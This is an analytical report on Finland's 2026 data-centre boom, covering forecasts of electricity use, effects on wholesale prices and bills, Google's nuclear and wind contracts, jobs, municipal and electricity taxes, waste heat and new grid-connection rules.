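Higher electricity prices would affect everyone in Finland, not just the people near a data centre who are troubled by noise and muddy water. The whole country is one price area in the wholesale market, as Fingrid notes, so a new centre at Muhos would push up the price in Helsinki as much as in Oulu. This worry predates the dispute over the felled forest. *Datakeskuksia yritetään suitsia uusin keinoin, jottei sähkön hinta pomppaisi* (Rämö, 2026) reported fears that the boom would raise prices on 31 August, nine days before Google's announcement.

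Fears that data centres will strain the grid and raise bills are reasonable. If data centres grow as fast as the industry now expects, they could raise the average wholesale price of electricity by around 10% by 2030, and by much more in cold, windless hours. There is much less evidence for claims that bills will rise by 40% or that national electricity consumption will triple.

### VTT's forecast

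The newest forecast is by the research centre VTT. The industry's Finnish Data Center Association published it on 28 October at an event in Helsinki. *Selvitys* (2026), an STT report in Demokraatti, does not mention who paid for the work, but a photo caption describes it as the association's study, so the association probably commissioned it. The association has an interest in high forecasts of investment and jobs, and the projects that raise those forecasts also raise the forecast of electricity use.

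The forecast assumes that companies will complete every known project that has a building permit. Taken literally, this excludes Google's three northern centres, whose environmental assessments were unfinished in October. VTT puts capacity in 2026 at about 450 MW, Helsinki Times reported. The table shows how VTT's range for 2030 converts to a share of national consumption.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
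| Capacity in 2030 | 1,953 MW | 3,368 MW |
| Electricity use at full load all year | 17.1 TWh | 29.5 TWh |
| Electricity use forecast by VTT | 13 TWh | 23 TWh |
| Average load this implies | 76% | 78% |
| Share of national consumption | 12% | 19% |
| National consumption this implies | 108 TWh | 121 TWh |

An average load of about 77% of capacity is realistic. Finland's data centres drew 285 MW in 2025, which is 77% of their 368 MW capacity in November 2026. The load is nearly the same in both columns, so the wide range must come from uncertainty about how much capacity companies will build, not how heavily they will use it.

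The percentage also depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. Finland used about 86 TWh in 2025, according to a Fingrid figure cited by the gas network operator Gasgrid Finland (2026). VTT assumed that other consumption, such as heating and industry, would grow. Without that growth, 23 TWh would be nearly 22% of the total instead of 19%.

Actual use in 2030 could easily be lower. A centre that opens in the autumn of 2030 won't use much electricity that year. Companies would have to add about 375 MW a year to reach even VTT's lower figure, slightly more than the industry's total capacity today.

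### How it compares with other forecasts

Forecasts of data centres' electricity consumption have risen quickly. The national roadmap, as summarised by Metsähallitus, put consumption at 1.6 TWh in 2024 and forecast 5–6 TWh in 2030. VTT's range is between two and more than four times that. According to Laine, Antti Poikola, the association's director, said in October that capacity could reach 2,800 MW by 2030. That is roughly the sum of today's 368 MW and the 2,446 MW of projects that Manner (2026) listed as decided or with a known starting date.

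Fingrid is the best independent check on VTT's forecasts, because it has to plan a grid for whatever gets built. It published two outlooks in late 2025 (Fingrid, 2025). In the moderate one, only projects at a very advanced stage go ahead, and national consumption levels off at about 100 TWh. Industry and data centres together use 45 TWh in 2030, only 7 TWh more than in 2025. Even VTT's low forecast has more growth than that, adding about 10 TWh from data centres alone.

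In Fingrid's high outlook, Finland attracts data centres, hydrogen plants and other industry on a large scale, and electricity consumption reaches 123 TWh in 2030 and 159 TWh in 2035. This is close to the national total implied by VTT's 19% figure. Fingrid plans the grid for the high outlook but stresses that this growth is not certain.

So 19% is a plausible upper estimate if nearly everything goes well for the industry. A share nearer 12% looks more likely for 2030, which would still be at least four times the present 2–3%.

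### Could electricity consumption triple?

Sakari Bister of Rein in the Data Centres told The Break—Down that data centres could "by some estimates" triple Finland's energy consumption. He did not name the estimates and presumably meant electricity, since total energy use also includes fuel for cars, heating and industry.

Tripling national consumption would raise it from 86 to 258 TWh a year. The extra 172 TWh equals a constant load of about 19,600 MW, or about 25,500 MW of capacity running at VTT's average load. That is more than three times the combined capacity of the projects on Manner's list.

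Only the figures for companies' grid connection enquiries to Fingrid are large enough to support the claim. The next table converts the capacity at each stage of the pipeline into energy, assuming a 77% load, and adds it to 2025 consumption.

| What gets built | Capacity | Added use | National consumption compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every data-centre enquiry to Fingrid | over 50,000 MW | about 337 TWh | nearly 5 times |
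| Every planned data centre, June 2026 | 7,777 MW | about 52 TWh | 1.6 times |
| Every signed connection agreement | 5,000 MW | about 34 TWh | 1.4 times |
| Data centres decided or with a known start | 2,446 MW | about 16 TWh | 1.2 times |

The estimate Bister had in mind may therefore count about half the enquiries, or it may come from a long-term scenario in which hydrogen and steel also grow enormously. Fingrid has drawn up several such scenarios. In the two with more moderate growth, it projects that annual consumption will rise to between 1.5 and 2 times today's level, including electric heating, transport and industry as well as data centres. Another scenario focuses mainly on data centres, and people who commented on it thought it included a lot of them.

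Companies routinely enquire about far more than they will build, whether they want to consume electricity or produce it. Fingrid notes on its charts, for example in *Kantaverkkotoimikunnan kokous 2/2026* (2026), that enquiries are not binding and rest on preliminary project information. Enquiries from companies that want to produce electricity exceed 400,000 MW, or about 27 times Finland's peak consumption, according to Fingrid's *Prospects for future electricity production and consumption* (2025), but they are not taken as evidence that electricity will soon be almost free.

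Other large customers are also waiting to connect to the grid. A Fingrid representative told ERR News that the company had received connection applications for about 60,000 MW from a wide range of industries (*Industrial and data center interest boosting demand in Finland's energy grid*).

A signed agreement is much firmer evidence. Since June 2026 the grid companies have also generally dealt with projects according to how far advanced they are, instead of in the order requests arrived, as they did before (law firm Borenius, *Government Prepares New Grid Connection Priority Rules*, 2026). This should make it harder for a speculative project to hold up a real one.

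### How data centres change the price

On the power exchange, producers offer electricity for each period of the next day, and the exchange accepts the cheapest offers first until there is enough to meet demand. The last offer accepted sets the price for all of them. Operators of wind and nuclear plants offer their electricity very cheaply because the plants cost little to run once built. Operators of plants that burn fuel ask for more, and the owners of hydropower reservoirs hold water back for hours when the price is high.

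A new data centre moves demand further along this list. On a windy night, the next offer costs hardly more than the last, so the price barely changes. On a cold, still evening, the cheap offers have run out, and each additional megawatt may cost far more than the one before. As a hypothetical example, if new data centres raised the price by €1 per megawatt-hour in 8,000 hours of the year and by €50 in the other 760, the yearly average would rise by about €5.25. More than four-fifths of that increase would come from the 760 hours.

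Samuli Honkapuro, professor of energy markets at LUT University, described the same pattern to STT on the day of Google's announcement. In Demokraatti's *Professori* (2026), Honkapuro expects Google's new centres to affect the price for short periods, potentially by a lot, and to worsen a price spike if they are running at full power when it comes. But the system has room for more consumption during the many hours when the wind is strong and the price is close to zero.

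The best estimate of the effect on the average annual price comes from the consultancy AFRY, which modelled the market for the government's rapporteur on data centres, Veli-Matti Mattila. If data centres use 2,500 MW in 2030, the price would be about 10% higher, even with growth in electricity production, according to EnergyMarketPrice's *The swift growth of data centers in Finland* (2025), which retells a Yle report. A constant 2,500 MW is about 22 TWh a year, near the top of VTT's range. If demand is near the bottom of that range, the price effect should be smaller.

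At an average price of €50 per megawatt-hour, a 10% rise is half a cent per kilowatt-hour. Before VAT, that would cost a flat using 2,000 kWh about €10 a year, and an electrically heated house using 18,000 kWh about €90. Households on an exchange-linked contract would pay more at once, while those with a fixed price would pay more when they renewed.

A price rise of half a cent per kilowatt-hour would add little to most households' bills. But if all users other than the data centres paid it on roughly 95 TWh a year, it would cost them about €475 million annually. Most of that money would go to owners of existing power plants, who would receive more for the same electricity.

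Finland would still have cheap electricity by European standards. In *Kantaverkon kehittäminen Suomessa ja Kymenlaaksossa*, Fingrid's Sederlund (2026) told customers in the Kouvola region that Finland's exchange price was the lowest in Europe in 2025 and had been among the three lowest since 2021. Low prices are part of the reason companies want to build data centres in Finland, but higher bills would still be unwelcome.

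### Where the 40% came from

The most alarming figure appeared on 30 October in a Tom's Hardware headline about Google's facility at Muhos, *Google hit with criminal probe over unapproved AI data center deforestation*, which continued "facility threatens 40% power bill hikes".

The figure's most likely source is a Fingrid statement about electricity consumption. According to Fingrid's estimate, reported by Borenius in August, the 5,000 MW of signed connection agreements would raise Finland's consumption by nearly 40% from its 2025 level if customers completed all the projects in full. Someone may have reported this as a rise in bills and attributed the effect of all the agreements to one site. The two figures are close, but no published reporting connects them, so this is a guess.

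A 40% rise in bills would require a much larger increase in the wholesale price of electricity than the 10% AFRY estimates. Electricity itself is only part of a household's bill, and the rest is network charges and taxes. If a household pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in total, of which 5 cents is the wholesale price, AFRY's 10% would add about 4% to its bill, including VAT. The wholesale price would have to roughly double to add 40%.

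It is still uncertain how much electricity Google's new centres will use. Google gave no precise estimate at its press conference in September. Two days later, *Googlen datakeskukset kuluttavat yllättävän vähän sähköä, kertoo Kalevan teettämä laskelma* (Kallio, 2026) summarised a calculation that the newspaper Kaleva had commissioned. According to the calculation, the new halls might use only half as much electricity as the steelworks at Tornio. That would still be a large amount, but nowhere near enough to double the price of electricity.

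### Can new power plants keep up?

Fingrid's rule of thumb is that every additional 10 TWh of consumption requires about 5,000 MW of new generating capacity and 1,000 MW of storage. So much capacity is needed because most of it would be wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their maximum. VTT forecasts roughly 10 to 20 TWh of additional consumption, so Finland would need 5,000–10,000 MW of new generating capacity by 2030. The upper figure is more than the capacity of all the wind farms Finland has today.

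Developers already have permits for more than 7,200 MW of wind and solar, enough to generate over 15 TWh a year, according to *There is already a solution to data centre electricity demand* (2026) by Suomen uusiutuvat, the renewable energy industry's association. That would cover VTT's low forecast comfortably, but not the high one.

These projects mainly lack customers. AFRY's *Report on impacts of data centers on Finnish electricity market* argues that stagnant demand has discouraged investment in new production, and that rising demand and prices would bring it back. AFRY therefore opposes restricting data centres as a way to keep prices down. The argument is sound for average yearly prices, but weaker for the transition, because data centres could be built faster than the wind farms. It is weaker still for a freezing, windless week, when another 7,000 MW of wind turbines and solar panels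 might produce almost no electricity.

Imports may help less than they do now. Sweden's grid operator forecasts that the Nordic countries' yearly electricity surplus will shrink from about 53 TWh in 2026 to 29 TWh in 2030, according to Argus. Neighbouring countries also tend to have cold, windless weather at the same time as Finland.

Gas-fired plants can run in any weather, and Gasgrid Finland has been identifying sites for them along its pipelines. In *Hallituksen esitys kannustaa datakeskuksia rakentamaan fossiilista energiaa*, Greenpeace objects that the government's electricity market bill would encourage companies to build such plants next to data centres, and that the plants could emit up to 30% as much as Finland's electricity production does now. Current emissions are low because 96% of that production is already emission-free, but the plants would still reverse some of the progress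 in cutting them.

### Google's deal with Loviisa

In *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland*, Frances and Vens (2026) promise that Google will add enough carbon-free electricity that its new demand "does not contribute to higher power prices for Finnish households". The largest part of this supply comes from the Loviisa nuclear plant on the south coast, which the energy company Fortum owns.

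According to Fortum's *Inside information* (2026), deliveries to Google under the 22-year contract begin in 2028 with a smaller share and reach 50% of the Loviisa plant's capacity from 2030 to 2049. Loviisa has two reactors of 507 MW each and produces about 8 TWh a year, so Google's half equals the output of one reactor, or about 4 TWh a year.

The agreement almost entirely reassigns existing electricity production from other buyers to Google. Fortum expects it to allow a 10 MW increase in the plant's capacity, about 2% of what Google is buying. Another increase of 38 MW was already planned.

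Google and Fortum prefer to compare the contract with a future in which the plant closes. Fortum says Loviisa could not have continued beyond 2030 without its investment programme of about €1 billion, and that it had yet to decide on some €700 million of that. If the plant would otherwise have closed, everyone else would have lost 8 TWh a year, so they are better off losing only the 4 TWh that Google takes.

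But if Fortum would have kept the plant running anyway, other users have 4 TWh less than they would have had. Fortum had strong reasons to continue. It held operating licences until 2050, it had started the investment programme, and forecasts of demand were rising steeply. But it also faced volatile prices and still had to do most of the spending, so a guaranteed buyer for half the output must have made the decision easier. The contract probably made the extension more certain, but Google can't fairly claim credit for all 8 TWh.

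The wind contracts more clearly add supply. Two new agreements bring the wind capacity Google has helped get built in Finland to 629 MW. At the average output rate of Finnish wind farms in the first half of 2026, that capacity would produce an average of about 150 MW, or 1.3 TWh a year. But this total includes older contracts, which Google has been using to match its consumption at Hamina.

Google has also contracted for a 94 MW battery near its Kajaani site, due in late 2027. Batteries of this type usually run for an hour or a few hours before they need recharging, so they can reduce an evening price spike but are of little use when there is no wind for several days.

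### Using less when electricity is scarce

Since a few hundred hours may account for most of the price increase, data centres could prevent much of it by using less electricity in those hours. AFRY found that if they could cut their demand by 20%, the highest price spikes would become much rarer and the average price would fall by more than €1 per megawatt-hour in a normal year. The effect would be greater in a dry year, when there is less Nordic hydropower.

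In AFRY's scenario, 20% is 500 MW, about as much as one Loviisa reactor produces. AFRY estimates that electricity users would benefit by €125 million a year, or about €1 for each megawatt-hour Finland would use in 2030. At a price of €50 per megawatt-hour, this would offset perhaps a fifth of the 10% rise. Most of the €125 million would come out of power producers' income, so the economy as a whole would save less than that.

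Honkapuro thinks that data centres that mainly train AI models could choose when to run, because a training run can be paused, unlike a search engine or a hospital's records system. But operators may not do this, because expensive processors bring in no revenue while idle, and an operator with a long fixed-price contract may have little reason to react to the exchange price.

On 9 September, Frances and Vens wrote that Google would explore with grid operators whether its centres could temporarily reduce their demand when the grid was under stress, as it had tried at Hamina during the energy crisis of 2022–2023. At the press conference the same day, Google's head in Finland, Antti Järvinen, said the centres would not adjust their demand much during price spikes. The two statements are compatible, because the grid is seldom close to a shortage while high prices are fairly common. Järvinen's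 statement is the relevant one for household bills because it concerns periods of high prices.

Fingrid wants data centres to be able to cut 30% of their consumption after a fault, in a power shortage or in another exceptional situation. Its *Draft for comments*, on which it consulted in the summer of 2026, contains new technical requirements for all customers above 30 MW. At the top of VTT's range, 30% would be nearly 800 MW, a valuable reserve on the worst day of the winter. This ability would not lower prices on an ordinary expensive evening unless operators also had a financial reason to cut back.

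### Who pays for the grid

A data centre pays for the line that connects it to the grid. Fingrid recovers the cost of strengthening the national grid behind that connection from all users through its service fees, which local network companies pass on to households.

Fingrid raised its grid fees by 8% at the start of 2026, citing rising system costs and a large investment programme to meet future customers' needs (Fingrid, 2025). Its income depends mainly on how much electricity the country uses, which had not grown. Existing customers have therefore begun to pay for a grid built partly for future customers. The effect on households is slight, because national grid fees make up only a few per cent of a typical electricity bill.

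Fingrid's fees may fall if the data centres are built. Data centres use electricity day and night, so they would pay for many megawatt-hours on each line, and Fingrid could spread its costs more widely. If they aren't built, Fingrid's other customers will have to cover those costs.

Where the data centres are built makes a large difference. In *Sähköllä kasvua. Varmasti* (2026), Fingrid expects the gap between consumption in the south and production in the north and west to widen on present trends, which would mean more electricity lost in transmission, more power lines and longer waits for a connection. Its rule of thumb is that moving each additional 1,000 MW takes another 400-kilovolt line. Three large campuses around Helsinki could therefore require a new line across the country, causing the kind of forest loss that opponents of Harjulinja complain about.

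A study commissioned by Google estimates that putting 1,000 MW of new demand in the Oulu–Kajaani region instead of the south would save Finnish consumers €520 million over 20 years (Frances and Vens). That is €26 million a year, or about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour at today's consumption. The estimate compares two places to build, so it does not support the idea that building in the north makes electricity cheaper than not building at all.

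Fingrid is revising its fees, whose structure has not changed for a long time. Fingrid (2026) wants the fees to better reflect what each customer costs the grid, and to encourage customers to limit their peak use and locate closer to where electricity is produced. It consulted on a detailed proposal until 14 August. Higher fees for new data centres in the south would give operators a reason to build in the north. If they still built in the south, the higher fees would leave less of the grid's costs for other customers to pay.

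## What do operators say Finland gains, and does it hold up?

Operators answer complaints about electricity and forests mainly by pointing to the investment, jobs, tax revenue and heat for homes that data centres bring to Finland. These benefits are real, but most are smaller than the published figures. Companies will probably spend more than half of the investment on equipment made abroad, and most of the jobs will end when construction does. The largest gain for public finances may come from the electricity tax, which the energy industry did not want the government to raise.

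### How the industry answered the protests

The industry made most of its case before the marches of 7 November. Its association published VTT's forecast on 28 October, 16 days after the protest at Google's office. Google's comments that autumn were mostly about Muhos. It apologised for the felling and said it would "cooperate with the investigation", according to DCD's *Finnish police open criminal investigation into Google over reported mass tree felling*.

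The Finnish marchers' main demand was a freeze on new projects. A week after the marches, the industry replied to the warning about noise but did not address this demand. Microsoft's comment on the Amsterdam protest did not address it either.

The building trades supported data centres more warmly. On 9 November Laine, speaking for building-services contractors, welcomed the boom as growth they badly needed. A month earlier Kimmo Palonen, who chairs the construction workers' union, had written in Rakentaja-lehti's *Datakeskukset, uhka vai mahdollisuus?* (2026) that without data centres the construction industry would stay in a miserable state for a long time. The union has an interest too, since its members would get some of the work, but house building really was in a slump.

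The technology industry's association, Teknologiateollisuus, concedes some of the harm. Its paper *Datakeskuksista kestävän kasvun ja TKI-toiminnan alusta* (2025) lists energy, land and water use as the main drawbacks, and argues that the right measures can reduce them. Sakari Bister of Rein in the Data Centres told The Break—Down that most Finns want investment, but "not at any cost". The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how large the benefits are and whether they justify the harm.

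### How much of the money stays in Finland

VTT expects construction worth €16.5–32 billion by 2030, not counting servers and other IT equipment, Demokraatti reports. That is about €11 million for each megawatt of capacity VTT expects companies to add, at both ends of the range. The investment forecast is therefore little more than the capacity forecast multiplied by a standard cost, so investment will be proportionally lower if companies build less.

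The equipment will probably cost more than the buildings. According to Demokraatti's *VM:ltä arvio Googlen miljardeista* (2026), the Industrial Union, which represents manufacturing workers, estimates from earlier projects that equipment, mainly servers, makes up 55–70% of a data centre's cost. At that share, companies would spend another €20–75 billion on equipment for the centres in VTT's forecast.

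The finance ministry estimates that 20–30% of Google's €13 billion investment, or €2.6–3.9 billion, will go to Finnish production. It also expects some knock-on effects. Janne Huovari, an official at the ministry, said most of the investment is in hardware that nobody makes in Finland. Matti Roitto, a researcher at the Industrial Union, said Google was carrying out a project in Finland with a calculated value of €13 billion, rather than really investing that amount there.

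The same proportions give a rough estimate for VTT's forecast. If everything except the equipment makes up 30–45% of a project's cost, and 20–30% of the cost goes to Finnish production, then about two-thirds of the construction money stays in the country. That would be €11–21 billion of VTT's total. The other third of the construction money would pay for imports such as building materials and cooling machinery.

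Google expects its project to add an average of €3.6 billion a year, or 1.2%, to Finland's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2027 and 2028. The two-year total of €7.2 billion is roughly twice the amount the ministry expects to go to Finnish production. GDP measures what a country produces, so imported servers add nothing to it. Huovari expects the effect to be below 1%. The ministry's estimate, spread evenly over the two years, comes to about 0.4–0.65% of GDP a year before knock-on effects. That is still a lot for one project, and Huovari called the investment exceptionally large for Finland.

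Huovari added that most of the money from running the services will also go abroad. This supports the protesters who object that forests are making way for foreign companies. But foreign ownership only partly explains why money leaves Finland, because a Finnish owner would have to import the same servers. Finnish companies and public bodies also use cloud services, but most of those services don't require a data centre in Finland.

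Erno Mähönen, a specialist at the employment ministry, thinks the indirect effects matter most, including whether data centres lead to new investment in energy production. Google's contract with Loviisa is one example. But the government warned that data centres could also keep out other businesses that might add more value, by filling the grid or raising network charges. It gave this warning in the bill that raised the industry's electricity tax (Suomen hallitus, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi sähkön ja eräiden polttoaineiden valmisteverosta*, 2025).

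### Jobs during and after construction

VTT forecasts that construction will provide 34,000–66,000 person-years of work in 2027–2030, equivalent to 8,500–16,500 people working full time for all four years. It expects only 3,500–6,000 permanent jobs in 2030.

The construction work would come at a good time. According to the government's bill, a data centre adds jobs when builders are short of work but may only displace other projects when builders are busy. Mähönen says that unemployment in construction is high, so more of the jobs should be additional. But Palonen notes that civil engineering is doing much better than house building. Data centres also need civil engineering workers to move earth and build power lines, and may have to compete for them.

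The number of permanent jobs at each site varies a great deal in relation to its size.

| Site or forecast | Permanent jobs | Capacity | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Hamina | about 400, including contractors | 80 MW | 5 |
| atNorth, Kouvola | about 200 planned | 430 MW | 0.5 |
| All of Finland in 2030, VTT's low forecast | 3,500 | 1,953 MW | 1.8 |
| All of Finland in 2030, VTT's high forecast | 6,000 | 3,368 MW | 1.8 |

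Google gave the Hamina figure in 2024 for a running site, while the others are forecasts. Hamina may be a poor guide to newer centres, because AI processors use much more power per building and the number of guards, electricians and technicians does not rise at the same rate. If the new centres have as few staff per megawatt as atNorth plans, Finland would have about 900–1,600 permanent data-centre jobs in 2030, not 3,500–6,000. VTT may be including suppliers' jobs, or allowing for smaller centres, which need more people per megawatt.

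Google's own job figures are much higher. It promises 37,000 jobs around the country during construction, including knock-on jobs, and 7,000 a year once the centres are running. The 7,000 is higher than VTT's highest forecast of permanent jobs for the entire industry, so the two figures must measure different things. Mähönen, who had not seen Google's documents, said it was hard to judge the indirect effect without knowing how many people the project would employ directly.

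Microsoft (2026) forecasts 725 local jobs from its Finnish data centres, counting its own staff, suppliers' staff and jobs that exist because those people spend their wages locally. According to the English edition (Microsoft, 2026), each job in a data centre creates 4.3 more in local businesses. If Microsoft used that ratio to calculate the total, only about 137 of the 725 people would work in the data centres, or about 45 at each of the three sites west of Helsinki. At the same ratio, Google's 7,000 jobs would include about 1,300 at its centres in four municipalities.

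One dispute in the European protests is whether residents will benefit from the jobs, 凤凰网 reports. Critics who expect few lasting jobs in Finland are right when the jobs are compared with the money and electricity involved. VTT forecasts that data centres will use 12–19% of the country's electricity and provide about 0.1–0.2% of its jobs. But a hundred permanent jobs would matter in Muhos, which has fewer than 9,000 inhabitants.

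### What a municipality earns

Owners of land and buildings in Finland pay a yearly property tax to the municipality where the property is. The municipality sets the rate within legal limits, which for an ordinary commercial building are 0.93% and 2% of its taxable value. That value depends mainly on the building's type and size and falls as it ages. Servers, the most expensive part of a data centre, do not count as part of the building, so the municipality collects no property tax on them.

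Janakkala, a municipality of about 16,000 people in southern Finland, expects €500,000 a year in tax from its planned data centre. At a tax rate of 1%, that would imply a taxable value of about €50 million. The revenue comes to roughly €30 per resident, and the total is enough to employ eight or nine teachers. The money would be useful but would not rescue a municipality in serious financial trouble. The revenue from the building will also shrink over time unless the company expands or renovates the centre.

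Municipalities also receive a share of corporate tax, but when a company operates in several municipalities, each one's share depends partly on how many of the company's employees work there. A highly automated data centre therefore brings its municipality less corporate tax than a factory with the same profit and more employees.

The government had been preparing a property tax reform that would have changed how the authorities value land and buildings. On 1 September it postponed the reform until after the election because owners would not have had enough time to prepare, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Purra* (2026). Municipalities now approving data centres therefore can't be sure how much tax the buildings will bring in later.

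The industry's forecast for all taxes is much larger. In 2025 FDCA expected tax revenue from running data centres, including knock-on effects, to rise from €100 million to €400 million a year by 2030. It expected construction to bring in another €1.7 billion in total. These figures include value-added tax and income tax, most of which goes to the state. They are also gross figures, so if an electrician moves to a data centre from another job, they include income tax the state was already collecting from that person.

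This is also why a project can be better for a municipality than for the country. According to the government's bill, data centres can attract workers from elsewhere in Finland and increase local property and corporate tax revenue. The host municipality gains even if another municipality loses those workers.

### How much heat reaches homes

A district heating company can pipe a data centre's waste heat to homes as hot water. The heat usually leaves the computers at too low a temperature for this, so heat pumps have to warm the water further, which uses more electricity.

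Nebius's data centre in Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, has been heating homes and buildings in the town for years and has supplied around two-thirds of its district heat. Google agreed in 2024 to give the heat from its Hamina data centre to the local energy company free of charge, and forecast that it would cover about 80% of the network's annual demand.

Supplying 80% of a town's heat may take only a small part of what a large data centre produces. At 80 MW, Google's data centre in Hamina gives off about 700 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of heat a year. The town has fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. If all of them had district heating and used an average amount, they would need roughly 200 GWh a year. The centre could supply 80% of that with less than a quarter of its heat. Most of the surplus goes into the sea.

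Nationally, data centres still provide very little district heat. They gave off about 2.5 TWh of heat in 2025, while Finnish district heating networks deliver more than 30 TWh a year, so even all of it would have covered less than a tenth of demand. VTT's forecast for 2030 would mean 13–23 TWh of heat, but demand is low in summer, and many of the new sites are in forests far from any large network.

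The best prospects for reusing data centre heat are near Helsinki. In 2022 Fortum and Microsoft announced a plan for data centres to provide about 40% of the district heat in Espoo and two neighbouring municipalities. That area has enough homes to use the heat of a very large centre. But residents may not pay less, because a heating company that gets cheap heat does not have to pass the saving on.

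The rules on waste heat used to be weakest for the largest centres. From 2022, new data centres had to reuse heat or meet an efficiency standard to qualify for a lower electricity tax, but the heat requirement did not apply to those above 10 MW. EU law now requires centres above 1 MW to use their waste heat unless they can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible, which may be quite easy for an operator in a remote forest.

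### The electricity tax and the relief that the government dropped

Finland taxes electricity at two rates. Households and most businesses pay 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour before VAT, while factories pay 0.05 cents. Data centres above 5 MW qualified for the lower rate from 2014, and in 2022 the government extended it to those above 0.5 MW that met the conditions. On 1 July 2026 they all moved to the higher rate.

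The savings from the old tax relief are among the few figures in this debate that come from official records rather than a forecast. In 2024, 15 data centres bought about 1.3 TWh of electricity at the lower rate and saved about €30 million, according to tax authority data in the government's bill. The government calculated that 3,000 MW of new centres would have raised the annual cost of the relief by about €380 million. Its immediate reason for ending the relief was to replace revenue it had given up by not raising VAT on sweets and chocolate.

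The industry warned that the change would drive investors away. In April 2025, Seppänen (2025) wrote for the energy industry in *Energiateollisuus ry:n lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle* that the mere threat of a higher tax had already stopped investments. When the government approved the bill that autumn, MTV Uutiset reported that the National Coalition, the prime minister's party, feared Google would give up its plans for Kajaani and Muhos. The government therefore began preparing new support to replace the tax relief.

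The new support would have cost about €30 million a year, compared with €47 million for the old relief, according to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). On 1 September 2026 the finance minister, Riikka Purra, announced that the government had dropped it because Finland's appeal to investors did not depend on tax subsidies. When protesters marched in November, the government was no longer planning new tax relief.

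Companies often ask for support they could manage without. Google lobbied hard for cheaper electricity and repeatedly sought meetings with ministers, according to *IS* (Littow Putkonen, 2026), a summary of a report in the tabloid Ilta-Sanomat. The company still announced its investment eight days after Purra's statement.

Smaller operators may be more sensitive to the tax. At a wholesale price of 5 cents, the change raised the cost of each kilowatt-hour by more than 40%, excluding network charges. Based on the rates compared in the government's bill, the Finnish tax is still lower than Sweden's but is now about one cent higher than Norway's, which might well matter to a company choosing between northern Finland and northern Norway.

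The higher rate also means the state collects much more tax from data centres. A 100 MW centre with the average load in VTT's forecast would pay about €15 million a year in electricity tax, 30 times what Janakkala expects in property tax. If data centres used 13–23 TWh in 2030, they would pay about €290–515 million, compared with €7–12 million at the lower rate.

The electricity tax that data centres pay could be enough to compensate other users for higher electricity prices. If data centres used 22 TWh, the state would collect about €490 million a year from them, slightly more than the €475 million that a 10% price rise would cost everyone else. But the money would go into the state budget, and it would reduce households' bills only if the government decided to pass it on.

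The opposition Centre Party wants to do so by doubling the electricity tax on data centres and abolishing it for households, according to Demokraatti's *Keskustalta sähköavaus* (2026). At present, the increase would not replace the lost revenue. Households use roughly 20 TWh a year and pay about €450 million in electricity tax, whereas doubling the rate for data centres would have raised less than €50 million at their expected 2026 consumption. It could raise enough in 2030 if data centres' consumption came close to VTT's high forecast and the doubled tax did not deter operators.

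## How did the government, parliament and parties respond?

The Finnish government continued to welcome data centres throughout 2026, but it had begun to attach conditions before the first protests. When people marched to parliament on 7 November, at least three laws affecting the industry were in preparation or already before parliament. These laws could give national authorities more influence over who gets grid capacity and which foreign investors may build. None of them would freeze new projects or limit their number. The parties mostly disagree about the conditions for building data centres, not about whether to build them.

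### What ministers said

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government first treated data centres as investments Finland had to compete for. In November 2025 its rapporteur, Veli-Matti Mattila, proposed keeping the electricity tax relief and simplifying permits for centres with high added value, according to a government release reproduced in Baltic News' *Finland sets out measures to attract data centres with high value added*. The government was already ending the tax relief, but it told the parliament, Eduskunta, that it had decided to secure data-centre investments useful to the economy as a whole and wanted a new form of support in place by autumn 2026, according to Eduskunta's published record.

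By autumn, the government had dropped the new support and ministers were talking more about electricity. On 1 September, Orpo called Finland "a very attractive country" for data centres but added that there also had to be enough power, Xinhua reported. Eight days later, Google announced its investment and Orpo was enthusiastic again. The Break—Down quotes him as saying that the value of the data economy "extends far beyond direct investment".

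Sari Multala, the minister of the environment and climate and a member of Orpo's National Coalition, responded more sharply to the news from Muhos. Demokraatti's *USU* (2026) reports that on 9 October, three days after the state authority told Google to stop work, Multala said that the case involved negligence and that the law had not been followed. Google, by contrast, said it had believed it was acting lawfully. But Multala also said that the law on environmental impact assessments did not directly allow anyone to punish the company. She could not say what part the municipality should have played in supervising the site.

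President Alexander Stubb commented after the marches, at the start-up event Slush. Maria Ohisalo, a Green member of the European Parliament, took his remark to mean that he thinks the benefits of data centres outweigh the harm (Ohisalo (2026), in *Datakeskus, sinun(kin) takapihallesi?*). A Finnish president has little power over energy or planning, so the remark matters less than a minister's would.

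The marches did not cause the laws in preparation, because work on them had already begun. Work on permits for foreign investors began in 2024. Multala had announced new rules for the grid by 26 August, three days before the first protests. The bill on environmental permits was in parliament by 9 October. The protests may still affect how strict the final versions are.

Local officials have noticed the mixed message. Jukka Saksi, a management researcher who also advises executives on communication, interviewed 40 municipal leaders in autumn 2026. One of his findings, reported in *Datakeskukset eduskuntavaaleissa 2027*, is that the state promotes investment but also wants to choose more carefully between projects. The same minister can express both positions.

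### New rules for connecting to the grid

On 8 November 凤凰网 reported that the Finnish government was advancing legislation to tighten controls on the AI industry's expansion, but it did not name a bill. The best match is Multala's planned change to the Electricity Market Act, although "controls on expansion" overstates what that change would do.

The law firm Borenius explained in August that grid companies have no legal basis for ranking industrial customers by importance. Since June they have generally prioritised the projects that are furthest along. The amendment would set rules for choosing between applicants when they want more power than the grid can carry. It could also encourage large consumers to locate closer to power plants.

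Suppose a substation has 400 MW to spare. A data centre that is nearly ready to build needs all of it, and a steelworks at an earlier stage needs 300 MW. The data centre would probably get the capacity under current practice, but the steelworks might get it under the new rules, depending on criteria the government had not settled by late August.

EU law limits what those criteria can be. The Finnish ministry preparing the change has pointed out that member states need not handle applications in order of arrival, but their rules must be non-discriminatory, transparent and based on objective technical and economic grounds. A rule that favoured customers able to cut their consumption in a shortage would probably meet those requirements, as would one that favoured sites north of a bottleneck in the grid. A rule that put every data centre last would be much harder to defend.

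Multala said the aim was to allow as much investment as the grid could take, not to reduce it. If the rules work as intended, some data centres in the south will lose their place in the queue, but the country could end up with more megawatts of data centres than it would have otherwise. That would help with power lines and perhaps with prices, but it would not satisfy people who want fewer data centres.

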